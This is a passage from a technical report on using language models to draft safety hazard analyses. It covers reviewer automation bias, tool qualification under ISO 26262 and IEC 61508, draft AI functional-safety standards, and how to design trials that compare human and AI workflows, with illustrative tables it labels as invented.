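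Engineers who have never learned to analyse a system without AI may be at greater risk. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments from 2026 in which software developers learned to use a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding faults, and they did not work significantly faster on average. Reviewers need those reading and fault-finding skills. A junior engineer who has only ever corrected AI-written fault trees may not know what a complete one looks like.

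### Feedback, practice and planted errors

People may be able to learn when to trust an AI, but most experiments give them no chance to. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. Participants saw the right answer after each case in only 10 of them. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases.

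Where participants received feedback, teams did slightly better than the stronger party alone (g = 0.12). Where they did not, teams did worse (g = −0.17). Both estimates are uncertain, and so is the difference between them. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers:

| | Effect compared with the stronger party (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
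| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

This may explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference overall. Someone who never learns the right answer can't tell a sound explanation from a merely persuasive one. However, the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways, and only 24 effect sizes combined feedback with explanations. None of the 74 studies tested the effect of feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others. Green and Chen ran such a test in 2019, and the people who learned each true outcome still misjudged their own accuracy and the algorithm's.

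Berger and colleagues also note that feedback has to be accurate and prompt. An engineer who overlooks a hazard may learn of it years later or never, so a team has to create its own feedback. For example, engineers can review an AI draft for a past project where later incidents revealed hazards that the original analysis had missed, then see at once which of those hazards they failed to add.

Regular practice without AI is another proposed remedy, but it has little direct evidence behind it. After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of the analysed examinations without it, yet their detection rate in those examinations fell. This suggests that setting aside some days for unaided work may not be enough if nobody tells engineers how well they did. It doesn't prove that practice is useless, since the doctors might have declined further without it, or the AI might not have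 caused the decline.

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking that people still understand work they did with AI. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI. If they could not, they would have to stop work on it until they could. For the tank, an engineer might have to explain why the controller's one-minute average is dangerous. Nobody has yet tested whether such audits preserve the ability to find errors. An engineer could also explain every entry in a draft without noticing that another is missing.

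If an AI is right 99% of the time, its reviewers may go weeks without seeing an error and stop expecting one. Planting a few known errors in its output would give them practice at finding errors, and they could learn the same day how many they had caught. Bertović planted errors in inspection reports to measure how many of them people would catch, but she did not test whether regular exposure to planted errors makes people better at catching errors.

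The most useful error to plant in a hazard analysis to test reviewers is an omission. Before the review, someone removes a hazard that earlier engineers had confirmed and keeps a record of it. If the planted omissions are too obvious, reviewers may learn to find only obvious ones. The team has to restore every removed hazard before anyone uses the analysis.

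## What engineering standards ask of AI-assisted analysis

A company that uses AI in safety work has to convince an assessor that the resulting analysis is adequate. Current standards mostly address this through tool qualification, which means showing that a software tool is reliable enough for its use in that work. They require less evidence about a tool when people are likely to catch its errors, so the amount required depends heavily on how well the company claims its reviewers will catch them.

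### A worked case: an AI that drafts an FMEA table

Suppose a car supplier has a language model draft the FMEA table for an electric car's charging system. A controller stops charging when a sensor reports that the battery is full. The battery could overcharge and catch fire if the sensor reads low, or if the switch that disconnects the charger sticks closed. An engineer then reviews the draft, which lists the sensor fault but omits the stuck switch.

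Part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers software tools. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) explains that the company first records the tool's version, configuration, purpose and operating environment. The company also records the highest Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) involved, from A to D, where D requires the strictest safeguards.

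The company then gives the tool two ratings. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction can neither introduce an error nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. The FMEA tool is TI2, because a missing row could leave a dangerous failure without a safeguard. Tool error detection is TD1 if the company has high confidence that something will prevent or catch the tool's errors, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 if its confidence is low or unknown. Together, the ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL), as itemis' *Tool Qualification* sets out:

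| Impact | Detection | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | Any | TCL1 | No qualification needed |
| TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | No qualification needed |
| TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 | Qualification needed |
| TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | Most rigorous qualification |

The names of the tool confidence levels can be confusing. Bagnara describes TCL1 as low confidence, meaning that the company needs little confidence in the tool. Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* calls the same class the highest confidence level.

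According to Tudoor, a company assigns a level to each combination of a use and a possible error, so one tool can have several. A cautious evaluation of the charging example might look like this:

| Possible error in the draft | What could catch it | Detection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong effect for a listed failure | Engineer compares the row with the design | TD1 | TCL1 |
| Severity rated too low | Engineer rates it again, but has seen the AI's rating | TD2 | TCL2 |
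| Missing failure, such as the stuck switch | Engineer happens to think of it | TD3 | TCL3 |

### How human review becomes evidence

A less cautious company could write "a qualified engineer reviews the table" beside all three errors and claim TD1 for each. Every error would then be TCL1, and the company would not need to formally qualify the model. Bagnara gives a precedent for crediting human review this way. If people manually verify the machine-level code that a compiler produces, the company can relax or drop the requirements on the compiler.

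The precedent works poorly for omissions. A reviewer can check a compiler's output against the original program, but has no complete list of failures to check an FMEA table against. On average, Bertović's trainees corrected fewer than half of the defects an automated aid had missed. That rate would hardly justify high confidence, but the TD class definitions set no numerical limit that would rule it out.

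Tetteh and colleagues' STPA tool relies on the same credit. They instruct the model to mark every standard it cites as needing to be checked, never to present its analysis as ready for certification, and to recommend that a domain expert determine whether the analysis complies with the relevant standard. These rules should prevent false claims of approval, but the expert still has to find whatever the model left out.

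A detection rating can also go out of date. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), David Bates of Harvard expressed concern that people will oversee AI less closely as its accuracy improves. After a company switches to a more accurate model, its reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors, even if there are fewer of them.

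Bagnara points out that a code-checking tool needs stronger qualification if a company uses it to justify dropping some of its tests. By the same reasoning, a company that shortens its FMEA workshops because an AI has already drafted the table should need more evidence that the AI is reliable.

### Qualifying the model itself

If the company accepts that omissions put the tool at TCL3, it can choose from four qualification methods. For ASIL C and D, ISO 26262 recommends relying on a record of previous use or evaluating how the supplier developed the tool. It more strongly recommends validating the tool by testing, or using one developed to a safety standard.

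A general-purpose language model is poorly suited to all four. Its developer is unlikely to have followed a safety standard or to let a car supplier examine its development process. A record of previous use is weak evidence if nobody knows which failures the earlier drafts omitted.

Testing is more practical, since the company can do it without the developer's help. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) tested a verification tool as a black box by running it on a set of test cases. But Bagnara estimates that validating a checker for coding rules takes thousands of tests, and validating a compiler takes tens of thousands. Few companies could assemble even a dozen FMEA tables that they know are complete.

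The tests also have to run in the exact configuration that engineers will use. Bagnara warns that changing a single compiler option can cause a checker to analyse the wrong code. A new model version or a reworded prompt could change an AI's draft at least as much, so the company would have to repeat its tests after each update.

Bagnara is also the technology chief of a company that sells code-checking tools, yet he calls claims about "certified tools" a "marketing hoax". He argues that companies can qualify a tool only for a specific use, and that the user bears final responsibility. If an AI vendor advertises that its product can reach TCL1, that claim probably depends on how well the customer's engineers review the output.

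### The classes in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts development tools by their effect on the software that runs in the finished system. Class T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that contributes to this software. T2 tools help test or verify the design or the software, so they can miss a defect but cannot create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the software.

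An FMEA tool does not fit neatly into any class. T2 is easier to defend than T1, since an FMEA is a way of verifying a design. A company could call the tool T1 because a table of failures is not software, but if the table omits a stuck switch, engineers may never write the code that checks for it. The choice matters because the company must assess how far it relies on a T2 or T3 tool and how that tool could fail, but need not do this for a T1 tool.

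### Siddique's case for workflow qualification

Siddique argues that tool qualification misses the main danger, which is that a plausible but incomplete hazard list can make the reviewer less likely to notice what is missing. Under current definitions, he writes, such a list does not count as a malfunction.

The first part of this objection is too strong for ISO 26262, whose TI2 class includes tools that fail to detect errors. A company could also make a skipped component count as a malfunction by specifying that the draft must cover every component on the parts list, but it could not write such a specification for failures nobody has thought of.

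Siddique's second point is harder to answer. Under ISO 26262, companies rate a tool's impact separately from the chance that someone will detect its errors, but Siddique claims that the tool's output lowers that chance. If he is right, a company that rates detection by how well its engineers analyse charging systems without the tool will rate it too high. The company could correct this within the existing rules by basing the rating on how many omissions engineers find after reading the tool's draft.

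Siddique also objects that the standards don't distinguish between workflows and assume that the AI drafts and a human reviews. He proposes workflow qualification, which means showing that people and tool together produce an adequate analysis in a stated workflow. ISO 26262 leaves some room for this because, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* notes, the confidence level depends on how a project uses the tool. If the engineer has already listed the stuck switch separately, it does no harm for the AI's draft to omit it. The company could then argue for a better detection rating with the same model.

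Siddique suggests three questions for the independent assessors who review a hazard analysis:

1. Which workflow did the team use for each part of the analysis?
2. If the AI went first, is there evidence that it performs well enough on comparable tasks for the result to match an engineer working alone?
3. Where did the findings come from, and did engineers do more than edit what the AI wrote?

A company can answer the first question from its records if it keeps dated copies of each analysis. The second is much harder to answer because Siddique's threshold depends on the strength of the competence shadow, which has not been measured. For the third, an assessor would need to interview the engineers as well as check the log, because the log can show who entered a row but not who thought about it.

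Siddique also regards the time allowed for an analysis as a safety-critical decision. An assessor could easily add a question about it, since most companies record working hours. But Siddique does not specify a test or a pass mark, so workflow qualification is still a proposal rather than a procedure a company could follow.

### The reply from existing standards

Defenders of the current standards can reply that tool qualification is one of several safeguards. ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 also require companies to show that their staff are competent, to review the analysis, and to have the work assessed by people whose required degree of independence increases with the risk. If an FMEA table omits the stuck switch, these reviews should catch the omission, whether a person or an AI wrote the draft.

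According to a passage Bagnara quotes from the railway software standard EN 50128, a company that replaces manual work with a tool can justify the tool's output through the same process steps as for manual work. On this view, an engineer should review an AI's draft like one from a junior colleague.

A junior colleague who wrote the table has worked through the design and can explain why a row is missing, so the same review may reveal less when an AI wrote the draft. The independence rules concern the reviewer's place in the organisation. A reviewer from another department can satisfy them while starting from the same AI draft as everyone else, and may overlook the same failure. Similarly, proof that an engineer is competent to find the stuck switch doesn't show that they looked for it.

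Assessors could address much of this under the present rules by asking whether at least one competent person analysed the system before seeing the draft. But without an explicit requirement, some assessors may insist on this while others accept a signature alone.

### The draft standard for AI

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC are preparing more specific rules. They started with a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces unchanged. The report's usage levels B1 and B2 cover AI used only during development, which would include the FMEA tool.

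The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III in 2024. According to the report, deep-learning models are more likely to belong to Class II or III, so a company using a language model may find no accepted solution in it.

Its scope is also narrow. It covers AI used to develop protective functions, such as an automatic cut-off for the charger, but gives no method for AI used to make a design inherently safe or to write warnings for users. An FMEA table can lead to all three kinds of safety measure.

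The follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. ISO and the IEC deleted the original single-document project in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, and a three-part series has replaced it. The scope of Part 1 includes AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Siddique cites Part 1 as a committee draft from 2026. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

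Annex C of Part 1 covers AI-based software tools. Siddique says that, like the older standards, it treats the AI's output as correct or incorrect and then addresses whether people can catch the errors. Companies should check his description against the final text before relying on it, because he is a critic of this approach, the wording may change before publication, and he gives Part 1 a different title from DIN's.

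### Fields that test people and equipment together

At the National Academies workshop, Mark Peters of the research organisation Battelle suggested adapting ideas from nuclear safety to manage the risks of AI. Nuclear regulators already assess people and equipment as one system. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use NUREG-0711, last revised in 2012, to review how a plant's designers have accounted for human performance. The review covers the division of tasks between people and machines, staffing, procedures, training and the design of the control room.

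It also includes integrated system validation, in which operating crews work through realistic scenarios in a simulator, using the plant's actual procedures and displays. Evaluators compare the results with criteria set in advance, including whether the crew kept the plant safe and how heavy its workload was. The validation team must be independent of the designers, and the crews should resemble the people who will run the plant.

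This is close to what Siddique wants, because a good display cannot pass if crews make dangerous mistakes with it. But the validation covers plant operation, not the hazard analysis that engineers do in the design office. A simulator can also show within an hour whether a crew controlled an accident, while a missing row in an FMEA table may have no visible effect for years.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning includes objectives for human-AI teaming. It distinguishes cooperation, in which the AI helps a person achieve their goal under a fixed division of tasks, from collaboration, in which the two share a goal and can change the division as they work. Applicants have to identify the users and their responsibilities. They should also design the AI to support a shared understanding of the situation and to request a cross-check when procedures require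 a person to validate its decision.

The teaming objectives are written mainly for people who use AI in aviation operations, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, and do not set a test for an engineer who uses a language model to analyse an aircraft design. A separate aviation standard, DO-330, covers development tools. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) explains that the requirements depend on the tool's intended use and safety level, and that a company can either verify the output manually or use a qualified tool. Manual verification of an AI-drafted hazard analysis again depends on how reliably a person can find omissions.

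### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors they catch.

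The article probably does not apply to most tools that draft hazard analyses. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, is itself such a product, or has one of the uses listed in the Act. The list includes safety components in road traffic management and in gas and electricity supply. An AI that drafts an FMEA table for the charger is used in design and is not a component of the charger, even though its omissions could make the charger dangerous.

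The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. From then on, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI will have to identify and manage its risks, but the Act does not specify whether an engineer or an AI should write the first draft of the risk analysis.

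## How to test a workflow before it is deployed

None of the experiments on order or review had practising engineers carry out a complete hazard analysis under several workflows, so a company that wants such evidence has to produce it itself. Siddique calls for controlled studies of this kind but doesn't set out a procedure. A company that designs fuel tanks could run the following trial. It is meant to avoid the weaknesses of earlier experiments, but nobody has validated it.

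### Choosing the test systems

The organisers need systems whose hazards they know better than the participants do. One source is the company's past projects, such as a tank that overflowed four years after it entered service because a driver started a second delivery while the controller was off. Participants get only the drawings and documents as they stood before the original analysis. The organisers' reference list includes every hazard identified in that analysis or revealed later by incidents, near misses and design changes.

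Testing a workflow on past projects can only show whether it catches hazards that have already come to light, which may not include the worst. Participants may also remember an incident, or the AI may have learned about it from a published accident report. Using unpublished projects from another site makes both less likely.

The organisers can also plant faults in a design. For example, they could connect the tank's two level sensors to the same fuse, so that one blown fuse disables both. A fault in the design tests every workflow, including the AI alone, whereas a row removed from an AI's draft tests only the reviewer. The organisers have to change every drawing and parts list to match, or participants may notice the inconsistency instead of the hazard. They can plant deadly faults that have never happened, but only ones they can imagine. A trial should therefore use both past and planted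 faults and score them separately.

### Equal staff and equal time

The trial compares an engineer alone, the AI alone, and the AI-first, human-first and parallel workflows. Every analysis that involves people gets the same staff and the same time, say 16 hours in total, including writing prompts, reading the AI's output and merging lists. An engineer in the AI-first workflow can spend all 16 hours on reviewing and searching, while one in the human-first workflow might spend 12 on the first pass and 4 on the AI's additions. Without equal staff and time, the company could repeat the uneven comparison of team sizes in Siddique's model.

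Engineers can't analyse the same system twice, because they would remember the first analysis. With 12 engineers and four systems, each engineer works on every system once and uses a different workflow each time. That produces 48 analyses, three for each combination of workflow and system, and takes 768 hours. The organisers vary the order so that no workflow always comes first.

Before the engineers start, the AI works alone on each system several times, because its answers vary between runs. The organisers save every draft and reuse them in the other workflows, so they know which hazards are missing from the draft each reviewer receives.

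### Scoring the results

Judges who don't know which workflow produced an analysis match its entries to the reference list. If an entry describes a real hazard that is not on the list, they add it and rescore every analysis, so that an engineer gets credit for noticing a hazard the organisers overlooked.

The judges count potentially fatal hazards separately, along with false alarms and the hazards that people found although the AI had missed them. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

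| | All hazards found (of 100) | Potentially fatal hazards found (of 10) | Found although the AI missed them (of 35) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85 | 9 | 25 | 10 |
| AI alone | 65 | 5 | – | 110 |
| AI-first | 75 | 6 | 10 | 30 |
| Human-first | 87 | 9 | 24 | 20 |
| Parallel | 88 | 8 | 23 | 35 |

Parallel analysis finds the most hazards here but one fewer fatal hazard than the human-first workflow. A difference of one could easily be due to chance, so the organisers should find out what happened to that hazard. They can do this if they log who first raised each finding, when, and whether it reached the final analysis. They might find that an engineer recorded the second delivery in hour 3 and that the person merging the lists deleted it in hour 15 as a duplicate of the stuck sensor. The company could then correct its merging procedure without waiting for a larger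 trial.

Engineers should also note the hazards they consider and reject. Otherwise the log won't show whether an engineer never thought of the driver or thought of it and then doubted it.

### Estimating Siddique's parameters

Siddique wants researchers to measure how engineers divide their effort, which findings they keep and how many hazards they discover independently. The trial's records supply all of these:

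| Quantity in the model | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Reviewer's remaining ability (α × β × η × γ) | Share of AI-missed hazards that reviewers find, divided by the share that engineers alone find |
| Attention (β) | Share of review time spent searching for missing hazards |
| Doubt (η) | Share of the correct findings absent from the AI's draft that reviewers keep after noting them |
| Lost time (γ) | Hours allowed after the company adopts the AI, divided by hours allowed before |
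| Acceptance (u) | Share of the AI's correct additions that human-first engineers accept |
| AI's anchoring on the engineer (r) | Drop in the AI's new findings when it sees the engineer's list first |

In the invented results, engineers working alone found 25 of the 35 hazards that the AI missed, while reviewers found 10, or 40% as many. To match the engineers' total across all hazards, the reviewers would have needed to find 20 of the 35, or 80% of the engineers' 25. The required share is 67% in Siddique's example because his formula assumes that the engineer's misses are independent of the AI's. Here the engineer and the AI miss 10 of the same hazards, so their misses are correlated, with a phi of about 0.28.

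Framing (α) is hard to observe directly, so it has to be inferred from what the other factors leave unexplained. If reviewers spent 60% of their time searching and kept 90% of their own findings, α would be 0.40 / (0.60 × 0.90), or about 0.74. Any error in the other estimates also affects α. Search time is especially hard to measure because an engineer may think of a new hazard while checking an old one.

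The trial can't estimate lost time, because it gives every workflow the same hours. Siddique's factor of 0.6 represents a manager cutting an analysis from 40 hours to 24. To estimate its own factor, the company can check its schedules or add a group of engineers who get 60% of the time. The extra group would also show whether findings fall in proportion to the hours. Twelve engineers are too few for precise estimates of any of these factors, which is one reason Siddique wants companies to pool anonymised measurements.

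### Joint Activity Testing

The result of such a trial depends on how good the AI's drafts are for the chosen systems. Joint Activity Testing addresses this by measuring how people and AI perform together as the cases get harder. Morey and Rayo write in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that they designed the method to help predict how a team will respond to untested situations. They refer readers to a 2020 conference paper, *Predicting Graceful Extensibility of Human-Machine Systems*, for the analysis. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) applied the method in the study of nurses and misleading predictions, reported in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*.

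The tank company could sort its test systems by how well the AI handles them without human help. Engineers then work on cases the AI handles well, moderately well and badly, both with and without the AI, and the organisers plot each workflow's results against case difficulty. One workflow may get gradually worse as the cases get harder, while another does well up to a point and then suddenly gets much worse. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page offering the technology to industry, calls such a sudden drop brittleness.

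An average over these groups can hide the worst results, as it could in the nurse study. The figures in this example are again invented:

| AI draft | Share of projects | Engineer alone finds | AI-first team finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 85 | 93 |
| Mediocre | 15% | 85 | 80 |
| Bad | 5% | 85 | 50 |
| Weighted average | | 85 | 89 |

On average the AI-first team finds four more hazards than the engineer alone, but in one project in 20 it starts from a bad draft and finds 35 fewer. A test of 12 systems picked at random would have a 54% chance of including no bad drafts, so the organisers have to select bad cases deliberately.

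The bad drafts should look as polished as the good ones, because obvious errors make reviewers wary, as they probably did in Bertović's second experiment. A suitable bad draft has the usual format and confident wording but omits a whole group of hazards, such as all those that can arise during maintenance.

The developers also write in AI Frontiers that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will benefit from an AI or recover from its mistakes. If that holds for engineers, a company has to test the people who will do the work, because assigning a risky workflow to senior staff won't make it safe.

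CSEL's *Joint Activity Testing* summarizes a 2021 conference poster from the Ohio State laboratory where the method originated, and reports that the method has been used in four domains. According to the AI Frontiers article, every test revealed significant weaknesses, even though each AI had looked impressive alone. These reports come from the method's developers. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the wider field, calls their work promising but "not yet definitive". Predictions about untested cases need the most caution, because a team's performance may decline gradually across three levels of difficulty and then collapse at the fourth.

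### Comparing the team with both alternatives

After a company adopts a workflow, it sees only the analyses that the workflow produces, not what the engineer or the AI would have found alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, September 2026) proposes a way to measure these missing baselines on a limited budget. It recommends keeping the workflow only if the team's average gains over the human alone and over the AI alone both exceed thresholds set in advance. With thresholds of zero, this is Vaccaro and colleagues' synergy test, applied to one organisation's decision.

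To show that the second comparison matters, Khosravi and Huo reanalysed two medical studies covering six settings and 8,723 judgements. They scored each judgement as 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of disease and y is 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise. A clinician who states an 80% probability of disease for a patient who has it scores 0.96.

| | Gain over clinician alone | Gain over AI alone |
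|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, four settings | 0.002 to 0.019 | −0.025 to −0.014 |
| Melanoma, two settings | 0.071 to 0.084 | −0.033 to −0.021 |

In all six settings, clinicians with AI help did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. Two of the gains over clinicians alone on chest X-rays could be due to chance. The six settings are not independent confirmations, because the chest X-ray data probably overlap with the evidence from the experiment with 227 radiologists. Moehring co-wrote that experiment and also produced the chest X-ray dataset.

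A coding benchmark had the opposite result. The AI alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone solved 18.89%, and the two together solved 31.11%. The benchmark was designed for collaboration, so it shows that a team can beat both alternatives but not that a typical coding team does. It also reports only overall averages, so readers can't calculate the gain on each task.

### Choosing which tasks to repeat

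Khosravi and Huo fill in the missing baselines with replays, in which a person or the AI does a completed task again alone. The company starts with a small pilot in which the team, the engineer and the AI all do every task. From the pilot it learns to predict how the engineer or the AI would do alone on later tasks. Each later task then gets one probability of a human replay and another of an AI replay:

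probability = √(λ × s / (m × d² × c))

Here s is the prediction's uncertainty, d is the estimated gain's distance from its threshold, and c is the cost of the replay. The weight λ shifts effort towards whichever comparison is harder to settle, and m keeps the total within the budget. A minimum probability gives every task some chance of a replay. Because of the square root, a replay that costs four times as much happens half as often.

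The calculation then corrects for the tasks without a replay. Suppose the team finds 18 hazards and the prediction from the pilot is 17 for an engineer alone, so the estimated gain is 1. The task had a 25% chance of a human replay, and in the replay the engineer finds only 16. The prediction was too high by 1, and this error is multiplied by four because, on average, only one in four similar tasks gets a replay. The estimate for the task becomes 1 + 4 = 5. Individual estimates vary widely, but their average is correct even if the predictions are poor.

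This method suits hazard analysis in that it does not require a complete list of hazards, which nobody has for a live project. A hazard that both the team and the lone engineer missed does not affect the difference between their results, so judges need only decide which of the reported hazards are real. The engineer doing the replay must not have seen the original analysis.

In 77.1% of simulations where one comparison was much harder than the other, the method correctly showed that the team beat both alternatives. Neyman allocation, a standard sampling method based on uncertainty and cost but not on distance from the threshold, did so in 65.1%. When the two comparisons were equally hard, the new method did worse (39.1% against 44.4%). Its advantage also shrank as human replays became more expensive than AI replays, and almost disappeared when they cost ten times as much.

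In engineering, the difference in cost between human and AI replays may be far greater, since an engineer may need days for a task that takes an AI minutes. The company can replay the AI on every task and spend its budget on human replays. A simple random sample of tasks for the engineers may then be good enough, and it is much easier to explain to an assessor.

### Whether a team has to beat the AI alone

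Khosravi and Huo's test is for deciding whether to keep a human-AI team when either the engineer or the AI could do the analysis alone. If an engineer has to sign off the analysis, it makes sense to use a weaker test and adopt the AI if the team does better than the engineer alone. Radpour would also judge the AI by that standard, by which the results from the six medical settings are mostly encouraging. If the team scores lower than the AI alone, the company should still improve its review procedure, for example by making engineers justify each deletion.

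Radpour's standard can be too easy to meet if the baseline is weak. Almost any AI would help an engineer who has half the normal hours, so the company should compare the team with a rested engineer who has the full 16 hours. It should also require the team to find at least as many potentially fatal hazards as the engineer does, because finding ten more minor hazards does not make up for missing one that could kill someone.

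### How many analyses a trial needs

Khosravi and Huo give a formula for the number of tasks that is enough to establish both gains:

n ≥ (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / (gain − threshold)²

The standard deviation σ measures how much the gain varies between tasks. For a 5% risk of wrongly declaring success, z₁ is 1.645. Both comparisons have to succeed, so each is given a 90% chance of detecting a real gain, which makes z₂ 1.282 and gives an 80% chance overall. The company uses the larger of the two values of n.

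With a standard deviation of 0.4 and a threshold of zero, detecting a gain of 0.10 takes 8.56 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 137 tasks. Detecting a gain of 0.05 takes about 550, since halving the gain quadruples the number. If each task is a two-day hazard analysis that both a team and a lone engineer must complete, 137 tasks take 548 working days, about two and a half years for one person. Detecting the smaller gain would take about ten years.

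A standard deviation of 0.4 is plausible when each task either succeeds or fails. Recall over dozens of hazards probably varies less from system to system. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the same formula gives about 19 systems for a gain of 0.10 and 77 for a gain of 0.05. The company could run a pilot to find out which standard deviation is realistic.

The trial with 12 engineers has 12 analyses per workflow, on four systems, so it can't rank workflows that differ by a few points, but it could still detect a bad one. Siddique's model predicts that AI-first work loses 17 points. Twelve analyses would probably be enough to detect a loss that large if the standard deviation is 0.15. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the company would need about 34 analyses.

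Testers can also get more data by dividing each system into smaller tasks, such as one valve or one control loop. But results from the same system tend to be similar, so the test needs more tasks than it would if they were independent. If the correlation between these results is 0.1 and each system supplies 20 tasks, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, from 137 to about 397, which takes 20 systems. Small tasks also leave out hazards that arise from interactions between parts.

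Detection of potentially fatal hazards is the hardest to test because they are rare. A team that finds all 10 in a trial could still have a true miss rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Finding all 30 of 30 would lower that limit only to about 10%. Planting faults is the practical way to include that many hazards in a trial.

### What simulation can replace

An AI Frontiers article argues that testing people and AI together is currently the only reliable way to predict how a team will perform. Its writers develop such tests, so they have an interest in the claim, but it is hard to dispute for AI-first work, because the company doesn't know how the AI's draft will change an engineer's search.

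Other workflows need fewer new participants. For parallel analysis, the organisers can pair what each lone engineer had recorded by hour 13 with each saved AI draft, and they need people only to merge the lists. Three engineers and five drafts give 15 pairs for each system, although these are not 15 independent results. For the human-first workflow, the organisers can give the AI each engineer's record from hour 12 and need engineers only to judge what the AI adds.

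A company could also have a second language model act as the reviewer. This would help find faults in the log and the scoring before any engineer spends time on the trial. It would not estimate the engineers' results, because a model doesn't work under deadline pressure or have years of experience with tank failures, and it may miss the same errors as the drafting model.

### Whether the first results last

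Engineers may use an AI differently after six months than on the first day. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. It defines four effects to measure. In the hypothetical example below, after six months, engineers who have never used the AI find 85 hazards, and those who use it for the first time that day find 90. Engineers who have used it throughout find 83, and those who lose it after six months of use find 80.

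| Effect | Comparison | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use today, compared with never | 90 − 85 = +5 |
| Habituation | Use throughout, compared with first use today | 83 − 90 = −7 |
| Global | Use throughout, compared with never | 83 − 85 = −2 |
| Skilling | AI removed after long use, compared with never | 80 − 85 = −5 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation. A one-day trial would show only the gain of five, and the company would adopt a workflow that later made its analyses worse. The AI can also harm the first few analyses before engineers learn to use it well. In that case, Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before anyone uses it on real decisions.

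A benefit may fade because engineers have come to accept everything the AI writes, or because they ignore it after too many false alarms. These problems need different remedies, and the numbers don't show which one has occurred, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews.

Siddique suspects that the harm from seeing an AI's draft is strong at first, weakens as engineers learn to compensate, and may return as they become complacent. This is a guess, but if it is right, a test in the middle period would show the least harm.

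Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four effects with a trial in which some people always have the algorithm, some never have it, some start using it at different times, and some have it from the start and lose it at different times. Five time points give ten possible schedules, so the trial needs at least ten people, and many more for reliable estimates.

A company with 12 engineers could use a simpler version. Six work with the AI for six months and six work without it. On the final test, half of each group has the AI and half does not. This creates four groups of three, which allow every comparison in the table, but only at the time of the test and with little precision. Unlike the before-and-after comparison in the Polish colonoscopy study, this design includes a group that works without the AI during the six months, so other changes in that period affect both groups alike.

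Wang and Baiocchi show that switching the AI on and off at random for each case, though it seems more efficient, gives biased results when people adapt, because the cases without AI come from people whose habits the AI has already changed. The 48-analysis trial has a mild form of this problem, since an engineer who works alone on Thursday may have reviewed an AI draft on Monday. Varying the order spreads the effect across the workflows but doesn't remove it. The company can check for it by comparing the engineers who worked alone first with those who worked alone last.

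### When to test again

Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays the same during the trial. A commercial language model may change several times in six months, so the company should fix the version if its supplier allows it. Their formal results are also limited to yes-or-no decisions with a single recommendation, although Wang and Baiocchi expect the ideas to apply to language models.

After an update, the company can run the new model alone on the saved test systems at little cost. If it misses nearly the same hazards and its drafts have a similar length and format, the earlier results with engineers probably still hold. If it misses different kinds of hazard, or its lists are much longer, engineers need to review its drafts in a new test. They also need a new test if the model improves a lot, because reviewers may check a better model's drafts less carefully. No research has established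 how large a change makes a new test necessary, so the company has to set its own limits before it sees the new results.

The human-first workflow needs less retesting after a model update than the AI-first workflow. A new model can't directly affect the engineers' first pass, so the company only has to retest how they handle the AI's additions. In AI-first work, an update can change everything the engineer does. A new prompt, a new review screen or a shorter schedule can matter as much as a new model.

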